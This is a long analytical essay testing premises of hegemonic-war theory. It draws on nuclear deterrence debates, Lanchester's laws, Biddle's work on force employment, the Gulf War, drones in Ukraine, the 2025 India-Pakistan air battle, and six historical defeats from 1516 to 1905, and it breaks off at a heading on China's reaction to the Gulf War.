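Power transition theorists can plausibly explain the peace between Britain and the United States by saying that the United States was broadly satisfied with the order Britain had built, since it already traded within that order and had no rival colonial system to defend. But geography and the German threat also gave Britain strong reasons to avoid a quarrel, so the case does not show that American satisfaction kept the peace.

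The wars still made a large difference. American industry had outgrown Britain's before 1914, but the United States showed little wish to lead. After the First World War, Britain owed the United States large debts, and in 1922 it agreed by treaty that the American battle fleet could equal its own. Yet the Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger thought the depression of the 1930s was so severe partly because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to.

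The Second World War ended that gap. In 1940 Britain gave the United States long leases on bases in the Atlantic and the Caribbean in exchange for fifty old destroyers. In February 1947 the British government told Washington that it could no longer afford to support Greece and Turkey. President Truman took over the commitment the next month, in what became known as the Truman Doctrine. Modelski treats this as the final step in the succession.

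War therefore seems to have accelerated the change in finance and naval power, and it probably had a larger effect on America's willingness to lead. Without the two wars, the United States would very likely still have become the strongest country, but it might have stayed out of European affairs for much longer. Britain declined through the cost of victories that it could not have won alone, while Germany, which was defeated in 1945, had never led the system.

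### Whether nuclear weapons have ended hegemonic war

All these theories draw on wars that ended with at least one winner. Two powers with large nuclear arsenals could destroy each other, so neither could expect to gain leadership by fighting an all-out war. The political theorist Hans Morgenthau concluded in 1961 that nuclear weapons had broken the rational connection between violence and the aims of foreign policy. If he was right, hegemonic war can no longer settle which power leads, as it did in 1815 and 1945.

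Gilpin agreed that no government could accept the results of a nuclear war, but warned against concluding that such a war was impossible. States still lived without a higher authority to protect them, and the nuclear powers still prepared to fight. They also feared that a rival's technological breakthrough might upset deterrence, as the Soviet Union did when the United States announced a missile defence programme in the 1980s. Above all, governments had seldom knowingly begun a hegemonic war. They had started smaller wars that grew out of control, and he saw no guarantee that a minor clash between nuclear powers would stay minor.

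Organski and Kugler were more sceptical of the nuclear revolution as a whole. They concluded that nuclear arsenals had not changed the structure of power underlying international politics, and that governments in nuclear confrontations had not behaved as deterrence theory predicts.

Ikenberry took the opposite view in a 2008 *Foreign Affairs* essay on China's rise. He argued that nuclear weapons had made war between great powers so unlikely that rising states had lost the main tool earlier ones used to overturn an international order. China would therefore have to rise within the existing system, which he considered easy to join and hard to overthrow. Deudney and Ikenberry (2014), in *Hegemony, nuclear weapons, and liberal hegemony*, note that readers often overlook how much Gilpin wrote about nuclear weapons and about how scientific change affects state power. They read his theory of hegemony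 as one part of an attempt to understand how technology and political order shape each other. A technology that made hegemonic war useless would then change how leadership passes between states, and the pattern of earlier centuries would be a poor guide to it.

Gilpin's warning and Ikenberry's argument are more compatible than they seem. Gilpin shows that a great war could still happen by accident, but not that it could still make any state the leader. If war can no longer transfer leadership, a mismatch between states' power and the existing order might last for decades, or it might shrink through bargaining, economic pressure or the internal collapse of one side, as happened to the Soviet Union.

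The United States and China could also fight a conventional war that ended before either used nuclear weapons. Such a war might be fierce and expose one side's weapons as inferior. But if both governments limited their aims and means, it would not meet Gilpin's criteria for a hegemonic war, and his theory would give no reason to expect the loser to give up its place.

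## Whether the side with better technology wins

The forecast's second premise is that technology decides wars between great powers. Better weapons clearly help an army, but testing the premise requires some idea of how much they help compared with larger numbers or greater skill.

### Quality against numbers

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester built a simple model of this trade-off. Two forces, with *A* and *B* soldiers, shoot at each other. Each soldier in the first force puts *a* enemies out of action per hour, and each soldier in the second puts *b* out of action, so the forces shrink at the rates

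d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

It follows that the quantity

*aA*² − *bB*²

stays the same throughout the battle. A force's fighting strength is therefore its individual effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, and the stronger force still has soldiers left when the other has none. This is *Lanchester's square law*. Numbers count twice because a larger force has more guns firing and also gives the enemy more targets to get through.

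Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 500 equally good ones. The larger force destroys the smaller and has about 866 soldiers left, the square root of 1,000² − 500². If the smaller force's soldiers are twice as effective, it still loses, and its enemy has about 707 left. As *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) explains, a force half the size of its enemy needs soldiers four times as effective to hold it to a draw, which in this model means that both sides are wiped out. To win, it needs soldiers more than four times as effective.

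The law assumes that every soldier can see and hit the enemy, that survivors switch their fire to new targets at once, and that effectiveness never changes. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) adds that the two forces must be isolated, with no reinforcements. If soldiers fight hand to hand, or gunners shell an area without seeing their targets, the *linear law* applies instead. Strength is then effectiveness times the number of soldiers, so the smaller force needs to be only twice as good. Most real battles mix these kinds of fighting.

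The evidence from battles for Lanchester's laws is poor. The square law's fit to American troop numbers at Iwo Jima in 1945 scores 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. But according to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), two rival versions of the law score 0.90 and 0.94, so the battle does little to show which version is right. The basic laws failed at Kursk in 1943, apparently because each side's effectiveness changed with the terrain and its tactics. Analysts also usually calculate effectiveness rates from the losses after a battle, so even a close fit is not a successful forecast. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, reports the political scientist Stephen Biddle's view that nobody has found empirical support for Lanchester's theory.

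The law is still useful as a warning that modestly better weapons may not make up for having far fewer of them. But it treats a force's effectiveness as fixed, when in practice effectiveness depends heavily on what the enemy does.

### The modern system

In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle argues that how an army uses its troops and weapons matters more than how many it has or how advanced they are. By 1914, firepower had made it suicidal to move large groups of soldiers in the open. The armies of the First World War gradually found a solution, which Biddle calls the *modern system*. Soldiers use cover, spread out, and advance in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down. Infantry, armour and artillery work together so that each protects the others. Commanders defend in depth, hold troops in reserve and concentrate their forces only at the most important points.

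Some armies cannot master the modern system. It takes long training, and junior leaders must be free to act on their own, which a government afraid of a coup may not want. As weapons improve, these armies suffer more and more, while armies that have mastered the system remain fairly well protected. Biddle therefore expects technology to widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but to make little difference when both sides are skilled.

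A much older study supports the same conclusion. In 1964, Trevor Dupuy found in a study for the US Army that average daily casualty rates in battle had fallen over the long run while weapons became more lethal, according to The Dupuy Institute. Soldiers spreading out and taking cover would produce this pattern, but longer battles could also explain the falling daily rate.

Biddle tested his theory on campaigns that seemed hard to explain by equipment or numbers. In March 1918, after more than three years of deadlock, German infantry broke through a British front, though neither side had a new weapon that could explain it. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, British armoured divisions failed to break through a deep German defence in Normandy, despite having command of the air and many more tanks. Biddle also found that the standard statistical measures of national capability predicted military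 results no better than a coin toss. Finally, he tested his theory with a computer simulation of a battle in the 1991 Gulf War.

### Why the coalition lost so few soldiers in 1991

In early 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in less than six weeks. About 795,000 coalition troops took part and 240 died, fewer than one in 3,000. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) calculates that the Israeli loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, also a one-sided victory, was more than ten times as high. Even the most accurate published forecast had overestimated coalition losses by a factor of three. Many people concluded that precision weapons had transformed war, and the result alarmed Soviet and Chinese officers.

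About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, had lost less than a quarter of its tanks. Many of these troops fought back. Both facts are evidence against the usual explanation, that air power had destroyed the Iraqi army or its will to fight before the ground war began. On 26 February an American cavalry regiment ran into a Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire.

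Better tanks do not fully explain this either. The US Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army did, although they attacked mostly in tanks designed in the 1960s. Those tanks lacked the thermal sights that let the Army's M1A1 crews see through darkness and dust. At the US Army's training centre in California, units in M1A1s usually lost mock battles against a well-drilled opponent with simulated T-72s, the tank the Republican Guard used.

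Biddle does not think Iraqi incompetence alone explains the result. The skill gap was probably about as wide when Israel fought the Arab armies in 1967, or when the British fought the Italians in North Africa in 1941, yet the winners suffered far heavier losses. He argues that the new technology made mistakes much more damaging. The Guard had piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were easy to see on the flat desert and did not stop tank shells. The Guard's forward observers also gave no warning of the attack. After weeks of bombing, many crews had left their tanks for air-raid shelters, and the Americans destroyed dozens of vehicles before the crews could get back.

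Researchers used the simulation to refight 73 Easting with some of these conditions changed. In the table, "poor positions" refers to the sand piles, and "no warning" refers to the observers' failure.

| Iraqi errors | Change to the American side | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions, no warning | None (as in the real battle) | 2 |
| None | None | Almost 50 |
| No warning | None | 5 |
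| Poor positions | None | About 2 |
| Poor positions | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Poor positions, no warning | Strung-out formation | More than 25 |

Correcting both Iraqi errors raised American losses from 2 vehicles to almost 50, more than 70 per cent of the force, even though the Americans kept all their technology. When only one error was corrected, losses were 5 or fewer. The attackers' skill also mattered, since a badly spaced American advance lost more than ten times as many vehicles.

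These results support Biddle's claim that skill and technology worked together, but they are weaker evidence that skill matters more. The Americans lost 40 vehicles when they had no thermal sights or air supremacy but the Iraqis still made their errors, nearly as many as when those errors were corrected. None of the eight runs pairs a well-prepared defence with an attacker who lacks the new technology, so they cannot show how much the technology would have mattered against a skilled enemy, which is the most important case for a war between great powers. The results also depend on the designers' assumptions, though the simulation started from an unusually detailed record of a real battle.

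The coalition would surely have won the 1991 Gulf War even with older weapons, so only its low casualties needed explaining. Because Iraq was not a great power, the war is also limited evidence about competition between great powers.

### Wealth as a predictor of victory

The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks that Biddle and others underrate material strength because they measure it badly. Biddle compared measures of quantity, such as the size of a country's army, with casualty ratios, which reflect the quality of its troops. There is little reason to expect the two to match, because a large, poor country may win by accepting heavy losses. Beckley also objects to using the outcomes of wars as a test. The materially weaker side has won about half of modern wars, but governments seldom fight when they are sure to lose, so the data include few hopeless cases. Many of the weak states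 that go to war do so because they care more about the outcome than their stronger enemy does.

The success rate also depends on which wars a researcher counts. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft found that the weaker side won about three in ten conflicts between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was much stronger. Material superiority predicted the winner of those wars much better than a coin toss would, but a 30 per cent failure rate is still high.

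Beckley reanalyzed data on 381 battles since 1900 that Biddle and a colleague had used. The side with the more developed economy consistently inflicted more casualties for each one it suffered. Once he took development into account, culture and education no longer made a clear difference, and democracies seemed to fight slightly worse. He argues that rich countries make more reliable equipment and can afford the fuel, spare parts and ammunition that soldiers need for training. If so, technology and skill are hard to separate because both tend to come from the same kind of economy.

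Beckley later built this idea into a measure of national power, economic output multiplied by output per head. Total output alone overstates the power of populous countries, which must spend much of what they produce on feeding, policing and governing their people. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholars' discussion of his book, describes the aim as measuring *net* power, a country's assets minus its liabilities. Output per head stands in for efficiency. In 1850, for example, Britain's output was half of India's but its output per head was four times as high. Beckley's measure therefore rates Britain as twice as powerful as India (0.5 × 4), which fits Britain's rule over India much better than total output does. He found that this measure predicted the winners of great-power wars and disputes over two centuries more accurately than total output or the standard index of national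 capabilities did.

For the United States and China, the answer depends on how one values Chinese output. At market exchange rates, the measure puts the United States ahead by roughly ten to one, based on the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025. Adjusting for lower prices in China shrinks the lead to a little over two to one. Neither ratio is much help in predicting the outcome of a war near Taiwan, where China could use most of its forces and the United States only some of its own.

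*Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) ranks the causes differently. It compared wealth, democracy and military capability across wars between states and found that all three contributed to victory, but relative military capability was the strongest and most consistent predictor. The historian Phillips O'Brien thinks state power rests on the ability to make the most advanced equipment in very large numbers and to keep developing better equipment during a war, according to *Why War Still Surprises*, The Bulwark's review of his work. A country with the best prototype but few factories would do badly by this standard, as it would under Lanchester's law.

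### How fast rivals catch up

A technological lead can decide a war only if it lasts until the war is fought. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz presents his *adoption-capacity theory*, which he uses to argue that the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial cost and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Expensive innovations that need little reorganisation spread mainly among rich states. Innovations that need extensive reorganisation favour newer organisations, which have fewer established habits and interests to overcome.

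To adopt aircraft carriers, a navy had to pay for the ships and aircraft, learn to operate them together, and promote aviators over officers who had built their careers on battleships. Very few navies ever ran large carrier fleets. Suicide bombing cost almost nothing. Several younger groups took it up, but the Provisional IRA, an established group with its own methods, did not. The theory implies that a leading power may be slow to adopt an innovation it can easily afford, because its forces are so well organised around the previous one.

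Gilli and Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, are more optimistic for the leader. They argue that weapons have become harder to copy as they have grown more complex. Many scholars had assumed that a rising state enjoys an "advantage of backwardness" because it can copy what others paid to invent. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and imperial Germany had comparable ships within a few years. A modern fighter, however, has so many closely connected parts that a copyist must solve many of the original designers' problems again, even with stolen plans.

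Some of the necessary knowledge is also *tacit*, meaning that engineers and technicians learn it by practice and cannot fully write it down. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote a former US defence secretary's remark that knowledge that nobody can write down "can hardly be stolen". In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they gave the example of jet engines, for which even a 0.1 per cent failure rate is too high in a single-engine fighter. China was still having trouble with engines and aerospace software at the time.

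The argument is a good explanation of why copying was slow, but it is less useful for predicting how long a lead will last once a rival can do its own research. China has since fitted its J-20 stealth fighters with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones, and in December 2024 it flew two new types of tailless combat aircraft. A rival also may not need to match a complicated weapon if it can find a cheaper way to destroy it.

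### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 with columns of armoured vehicles. Ukraine, which had far fewer people, relied increasingly on small drones to find and attack Russian troops. In May 2023 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. After four years of war it was using about 9,000 a day, according to an essay for the Hoover Institution.

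Drones helped Ukraine, the weaker side, make up for its lack of soldiers. But according to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, Russia also built effective drone forces after a slow start, and it had always been strong in *electronic warfare*, which includes jamming an enemy's radio and satellite signals. The defence analyst Daniel Patt told Congress in 2024 that the hit rate of the American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by satellite navigation, fell in Ukraine from about 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks as the Russians adjusted their jamming.

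The Russian and Ukrainian armies both jammed the radio links that controlled drones. In 2024 Russian units began to use drones that trailed a thin optical fibre, which jamming cannot affect, and Ukrainian units soon used them as well. These drones were less complex than a fighter engine, and cheap parts and civilian suppliers made them easy to copy, so the army that had adapted most recently often held the advantage for a time.

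In *Back in the Trenches* (2023), Biddle argued that countermeasures had kept the net effect of new technology small, and that the war in Ukraine showed evolution in warfare rather than revolution. An essay for the Hoover Institution takes the opposite view, arguing that drones have sharply reduced the value of the tank and that manned aircraft had almost disappeared from the skies over the trenches by the war's second year.

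Drone use has grown enormously since Biddle wrote, and he probably underestimated how much drones would change daily life at the front, where soldiers can hardly move in the open without being seen. His claim about results has held up better, since the front moved slowly after late 2022 and drones mostly helped whichever side was defending.

The war in Ukraine is also a poor test of one country's technology against another's. Ukraine depended on American satellites for surveillance and on the Starlink satellite network for communications, while Russian weapons contained many foreign parts. The outcome of the fighting depended largely on how fast each army learned from its own units and got new equipment to them.

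### The air fighting of May 2025

On 7 May 2025 India attacked targets in Pakistan in response to the killing of 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. In the large air battle that followed, both sides fired long-range missiles, and their aircraft generally stayed on their own side of the border. Pakistan flew J-10C fighters armed with PL-15 missiles, both made in China. India's aircraft included French-made Rafales and Russian designs.

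Pakistan said that it had shot down five Indian aircraft, later raised to six, including three Rafales. American officials told Reuters that Pakistani J-10s had shot down at least two Indian aircraft, at least one of them a Rafale. India later struck several Pakistani air bases with missiles before a ceasefire on 10 May. At the end of May, India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, admitted some losses and blamed tactical mistakes, which he said the air force had corrected within two days. India has since claimed that it shot down six Pakistani aircraft, which Pakistan denies.

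The battle is good evidence, even as a single success, that a Chinese fighter and missile can destroy a modern Western aircraft in combat, which nobody had been able to show before. The battle also gives some idea of the missile's range. Reuters later reported that Indian pilots had expected the export version to have an effective range of about 150 kilometres, while Pakistani officials said they had fired from around 200.

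It is much weaker evidence that Chinese weapons are better than Western ones. If the Indian pilots misjudged the range, part of the result came from faulty intelligence, and the same aircraft flown further back might have survived. Indian officers have also said the government told them not to attack Pakistani military sites or air defences on the first night. Pakistan's fighters received information from other aircraft, including Swedish-made radar planes, so the winning system was not wholly Chinese. The missiles that hit Pakistani air bases three days later got past air defences that China had largely supplied.

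There were also too few losses to support a comparison. If two air forces were equal and each loss was as likely to fall on either, one of them would suffer all of the first three losses a quarter of the time. The uncertainty is greater than this, because aircraft flying on the same mistaken estimate of a missile's range are likely to be lost together. Judging the equipment itself would require several engagements with different crews and orders, and a count of the missiles that missed.

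## Defeats blamed on inferior weapons, and what followed

The forecast's third premise is that if a leading power loses a war because of inferior technology, it will also lose its leadership. People have blamed many famous defeats on the loser's weapons, and six of them, between 1516 and 1905, make a reasonable test. A case supports the premise only if the loser was the leading power in its system, had worse weapons in the field, lost because of them, and then lost its leadership to another power.

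### Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman guns

The Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt and Syria from 1250. They built their army around mounted archers, whom they bought as slaves, mostly from the Caucasus and the lands north of the Black Sea, and trained for years. The historian Somel calls the sultanate a major Islamic empire that had controlled most of the Middle East. But by the early sixteenth century, the Ottomans were at least as strong.

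On 24 August 1516 the Ottoman sultan Selim I fought the Mamluks at Marj Dabiq, in northern Syria. He had chained together some 300 wagons carrying cannon and placed about 10,000 infantry behind them, most with handguns. The Mamluk cavalry could not break through, and their sultan died. Selim won again outside Cairo in January 1517.

In 1956 the historian David Ayalon blamed the Mamluks' defeat on their stubborn loyalty to the bow. *Mounted Archery and Firearms* objects that he never examined whether the bow was the worse weapon. A trained archer could shoot six arrows in the time a gunner took to fire once, and nobody could reload a gun on horseback. But shot pierced metal better than arrows, and a recruit could learn to use a gun in a week. Guns therefore let the Ottomans raise infantry much faster than the Mamluks could train horsemen.

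The Mamluk sultans had used cannon in sieges since the fourteenth century and were sending infantry with handguns to the front by 1490. Their cavalry resented the new troops, and in 1498 horsemen killed the commander of a unit of black slave gunmen and fifty of his men. A shortage of materials was probably the bigger problem. Egypt and Syria had little timber, copper or iron, so the sultans had to import them from Europe or from the Ottomans themselves.

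Treachery also played a part at Marj Dabiq. According to The National Interest's *500 Years Ago, This Battle Changed the Middle East Forever*, the armies were about equal in size, but the governor of Aleppo called a retreat on the Mamluk left and spread a rumour that the sultan was dead. The article still considers Ottoman firepower the main cause of the defeat, which seems right. The two battles brought the Arab heartlands, including Mecca and Medina, under Ottoman rule (Ágoston 2013, *War-Winning Weapons*), so the Mamluk case fits the premise well.

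Persia had faced the same weapons two years earlier and survived. Selim beat the Persian shah Ismail at Chaldiran in 1514 with chained gun wagons, which the Persian cavalry had never faced. Ismail withdrew to the Iranian plateau and burned the land in front of the Ottomans. He ordered fifty gun wagons of his own, and in 1528 the Persians used such wagons to defeat the Uzbeks. The Mamluks also tried to copy the wagons after Marj Dabiq, but they had only five months and no mountains to protect them.

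### China after the Opium War

Britain went to war with China in 1839 after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium. An essay for the Hoover Institution puts the British force at nearly 20,000 troops and three dozen modern warships, against about 100,000 defenders. An 1847 report to the British government, cited by MIT Visualizing Cultures, listed 69 British dead and 451 wounded in combat and estimated Chinese casualties at 18,000 to 20,000, or about 35 to 38 for each British casualty. Disease did the British more harm than combat did; one Madras regiment of 560 men had only 50 fit for duty.

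The gap in weapons was very wide. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why did the British surpass China in matters military?* (2016), Tonio Andrade describes steamships that destroyed war junks, towed sailing ships into position and carried messages fast enough to coordinate the whole campaign. Industrial ironworks also supplied better metal for guns. But he says industry is only part of the answer, and elsewhere in *The Gunpowder Age* he gives much of the credit to the scientific study of ballistics. In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangzi, and the emperor agreed to negotiate.

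When the First Opium War began in 1839, China led East Asia, but the weapons its forces used were far behind Britain's, and it lost largely for that reason. Britain did not then become the region's leader. The Treaty of Nanking gave Britain Hong Kong and opened several Chinese ports to British trade, but Korea, Vietnam and the Ryukyu Islands kept sending tribute to Beijing. Britain wanted to trade with China and had little interest in replacing it as regional leader.

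The defeat did not lead quickly to reform either. The official Wei Yuan wrote at length about what had gone wrong. According to the Asia Society, he thought China lacked the technical and tactical knowledge to fight Western armies and understood too little about international politics to play its enemies off against one another. But the historian Elleman calls the naval reforms that followed faltering and largely unsuccessful. A serious reform programme began only in 1861, after a second defeat by Britain and France and during the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that killed many millions. Japanese readers took up Wei's work eagerly in the 1850s, so Japan may have learned more from the war than the Qing court did.

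### Russia in the Crimea

After 1815 Russia had the largest army in Europe and helped suppress revolutions across the continent, but Britain was richer and ruled the sea. When Russia attacked the Ottoman Empire in 1853, Britain and France joined the Ottomans, and their main campaign was a long siege of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in Crimea.

In the usual account, as in EBSCO's *Crimean War (weapons and warfare)*, the allies had accurate Minié and Enfield rifles while most Russians carried outdated smoothbore muskets. The allies also had steam warships, and they could supply their armies by sea more easily than Russia could by cart, because no railway ran to Crimea.

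*“Catastrophe” or not* (Ruzhitskaya, 2024) reviews historians who now think the gap in weapons mattered less and that Russia's backwardness has been greatly exaggerated. They argue that Russia's position was hopeless from the start because it had no allies and had to guard several widely separated fronts. This explains well why the tsar made peace, since Austria had threatened to join his enemies, but it doesn't explain as well why Russia lost most of the battles on its own soil. Russia probably lost the campaign in Crimea because of inferior rifles and transport, and its isolation prevented it from making up for that elsewhere.

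The peace of 1856 barred Russia from keeping a fleet on the Black Sea. Russia lost much of its influence to Napoleon III's France and turned to reform. Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861, created local assemblies and new courts in 1864, and introduced general conscription in 1874. Russia then beat the Ottomans in 1877–78.

### France had the better rifle

France's new standing did not last. Wawro writes in *The Franco-Prussian War* that France looked like "the umpire of Europe" in the 1860s but had become an average great power. It had 35 million people, while Prussia had 19 million and the smaller German states another 20 million, so a united Germany would outnumber France.

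In 1870 most French infantry carried the Chassepot, a breech-loading rifle with a range of about 1,300 yards. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Chassepot rifle* says the army had issued more than a million. The Prussian needle gun, in service since the 1840s, had a much shorter range. According to Military History Now's *Victory 1870* (2022), the Chassepot caused most of the German casualties.

In the Franco-Prussian War, German artillery did most of the damage to French forces. Krupp had supplied Prussia with steel breech-loading guns, which fired faster and more accurately than France's mostly muzzle-loading cannon. France could have had similar guns. New World Encyclopedia's *Franco-Prussian War* reports that French experts saw the Krupp guns demonstrated in Belgium early in 1868 and praised them. Marshal Le Bœuf wrote "nothing to do" on the file, apparently to protect a French manufacturer.

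The Germans had advantages besides artillery. EBSCO's *Battle of Sedan* says that France had more men at first, 400,000 to 300,000, but wasted that advantage because it had no proper plans and its commanders were divided. The Prussian general staff had already planned how to move its armies by rail. Understanding Society's *The Franco-Prussian War* (2009) discusses the historian Michael Howard's judgement that Prussia had kept up with changes in warfare, including changes in organisation, while France had not. With Krupp guns, France would surely have lost fewer men and perhaps held out longer, but it is hard to say whether it would have won.

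Leadership on the continent passed to the new German Empire, which its princes proclaimed at Versailles during the Franco-Prussian War. France lost Alsace and part of Lorraine but remained a great power. It introduced conscription in 1872, and in 1897 adopted a 75-millimetre field gun that was then the best in the world.

Other armies did not always learn the right lesson from the war. StrategyPage's review of Wawro's book notes that every great power eventually copied the Prussian general staff. France also adopted Prussian infantry tactics, which had been disastrous, even though artillery had won the battles.

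### China had the bigger battleships

After 1861, Chinese reformers built arsenals, shipyards and a modern fleet under a programme they called *self-strengthening*. By 1890 the northern squadron, the Beiyang Fleet, was "even larger than the U.S. Navy", according to a source quoted in Military Strategy Magazine. The fleet's two German-built battleships were bigger and more heavily armed than any Japanese ship. When China and Japan went to war over Korea in 1894, most foreign observers expected China to win.

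Chinese and Japanese fleets of about a dozen ships each fought near the mouth of the Yalu River on 17 September 1894. The Japanese sank four or five Chinese ships and lost none. *The Importance of the Battle of the Yalu* (Jamison, 2025) explains that China had bought most of its ships between 1882 and 1887, while most of Japan's dated from after 1890. The Japanese ships were faster and carried quick-firing guns, which could fire about five shells a minute in battle. These guns rarely sank a ship by themselves, but they killed crews and started fires.

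Elman (2004), in *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms*, reports that the Chinese hit with about 10 per cent of their shots and the Japanese with about 15 per cent, and that the Japanese could fire three times the weight of shell in a long exchange. If both ratios held throughout the battle, Japan landed roughly four and a half times as much shell by weight as China, and its rate of fire contributed more to this than its accuracy.

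China had the bigger ships but the worse guns for this kind of battle. Its officials had asked for quick-firing guns before the war but had not got them. Because of corruption, some Chinese shells contained cement or sand instead of explosive. China's four fleets together had about twice as many large ships as Japan, but the Beiyang Fleet fought almost alone. Its commanders had kept out of the southern fleet's battle with France in 1884, and the southern officers now largely kept out of the fight with Japan.

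Inferior weapons explain even less of the defeat on land. Elman summarises research by the historian Allen Fung, who found that the Chinese armies were well equipped early in the war but lost because the Japanese were better trained and brought more men to the major battles.

By early 1895 the Beiyang Fleet had ceased to exist. Rhodes (2020) records in *Same Water, Different Dreams* that the Chinese scuttled one of the fleet's two battleships and the Japanese captured the other, which later fought for Japan against Russia. China paid a huge indemnity, gave up Taiwan and recognised Korea's independence.

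Jamison dates the end of centuries of Chinese hegemony to this peace, but little of that hegemony was left by then. Japan had annexed the Ryukyu Islands in 1879, France had taken Vietnam by 1885, and Fung calls Korea China's "largest, oldest and last vassal". Japan did not simply take China's place, because Russia, Germany and France forced it to hand back the Liaodong Peninsula in southern Manchuria, which Russia soon leased for itself.

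### Russia against Japan

Paine, in *The Impact of the Sino-Japanese War (1894–5) on Russian Foreign Policy*, treats that war as the first stage of a longer struggle between Japan and Russia. The second stage began in 1904, when Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, on a peninsula where the first war had also been fought. Russia was a great power competing for influence in north-east Asia, but it did not lead the region.

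Russia was not clearly behind Japan in weapons. Its newest field gun fired faster and further than the main Japanese one, although many crews had barely practised with it. At Tsushima in May 1905, Russia had eight battleships, several of them new, to Japan's four, and lost all eight. The Japanese had better shells and rangefinders and much more practice in gunnery. The Russian ships were overloaded, and their crews were tired after sailing halfway round the world from the Baltic. On land, Russia had to supply its army over thousands of kilometres of mostly single-track railway.

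Russia made peace mainly because revolution had broken out at home. Japan, which had almost run out of money, became the strongest power in north-east Asia and annexed Korea in 1910. Russia remained a great power, and by 1914 German generals feared its rapid recovery.

### How often the premise held

| War | Did the loser lead? | Was it behind in fielded weapons? | Did it lose for that reason? | Did leadership pass? |
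|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamluks against Ottomans, 1516–17 | In its region, with the Ottomans as rivals | Yes, in firearms and gun wagons | Largely | Yes, to the Ottomans, by conquest |
| China against Britain, 1839–42 | Yes, in East Asia | Yes, by a wide margin | Largely | No |
| Russia in the Crimea, 1853–56 | No, but it was the strongest land power | Yes, though historians dispute by how much | Partly | Influence passed to France for about 15 years |
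| France against Prussia, 1870–71 | In appearance, on the continent | Ahead in rifles, behind in artillery | Partly | Yes, to Germany, on the continent |
| China against Japan, 1894–95 | In what remained of its old sphere | Ahead in battleships, behind in quick-firing guns | Partly at sea, hardly on land | Yes, but Japan and Russia disputed it until 1905 |
| Russia against Japan, 1904–05 | No | In some naval equipment, not overall | Only in small part | Japan became the leading regional power |

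The Mamluks and China in 1839 are the only clear cases of a regional leader losing mainly because it had worse weapons. The Mamluks lost their leadership because the Ottomans conquered them, while China kept its own for decades because Britain did not try to conquer it.

Leadership passed more clearly after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 and the Sino-Japanese War of 1894. The losers, France and China, were each ahead in some weapons and behind in others. Both countries' positions were already weakening, as German population and industry were overtaking France's and China had lost most of its tributaries. The defeats seem to have hastened and revealed these changes, although German unification might have taken a different form without the war with France.

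None of the losers led the whole international system. Britain did for most of the nineteenth century, and it appears here only as a winner. The list is also biased in favour of the premise, because these wars are famous partly as stories about weapons. Even so, only one of the six wars supports the premise without serious qualification.

### Soviet alarm without a defeat

A government can also learn that its weapons are inferior without losing a war. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, warned that computers, sensors and precise long-range missiles were making conventional weapons almost as destructive as small nuclear ones. Soviet theorists described a *reconnaissance-strike complex*, a network that linked sensors directly to missiles. They understood the idea early, but Soviet industry struggled to make the electronics it required.

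A battle in Lebanon made the warning more urgent. On 9 June 1982 Israel attacked Soviet-made air-defence missiles that Syria had placed in the Bekaa Valley. Israel used drones to trick the Syrian crews into turning on their radars, which showed Israeli missiles and aircraft where to strike. Israel destroyed most of the 19 batteries within hours. Over the following days it shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft and said it had lost none in air combat.

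Soviet officials publicly blamed the Syrian crews, with some justification. Benjamin Lambeth of the RAND Corporation argued in 1984 that Israel would probably have won even if the two sides had swapped equipment. But Soviet officers could not be sure that their own crews would do much better. According to the American journalist Leslie Gelb, Ogarkov told him in 1983 that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and wondered whether that was possible without a political revolution.

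Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and began by investing heavily in machinery and electronics. Historians disagree about how much the military gap drove his reforms:

- The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth stress material decline. In their view, the cost of competing with richer countries while cut off from the world economy left Soviet leaders with few attractive choices.
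- Archie Brown and Robert English give more weight to Gorbachev and to new ideas among his advisers. Another leader, they argue, could have cut spending elsewhere and carried on the rivalry for years.
- In *Collapse* (2021), Vladislav Zubok blames the break-up of the Soviet Union mainly on the reforms themselves, which wrecked its finances and weakened the central government.

These views are partly compatible. The technology gap helps explain why many Soviet officers and officials accepted the need for reform in 1985, but it explains much less about why the state fell apart six years later, when it still had an intact army and thousands of nuclear weapons.

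Communist governments had already fallen across Eastern Europe when the Gulf War ended in February 1991, so the war came too late to start the Soviet bloc's collapse. The Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, admitted that Iraq's largely Soviet-made air defences had mostly failed, and he called for a review of Soviet air defences. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of that year, although the United States had never defeated it in battle.

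### China's reaction to the Gulf War

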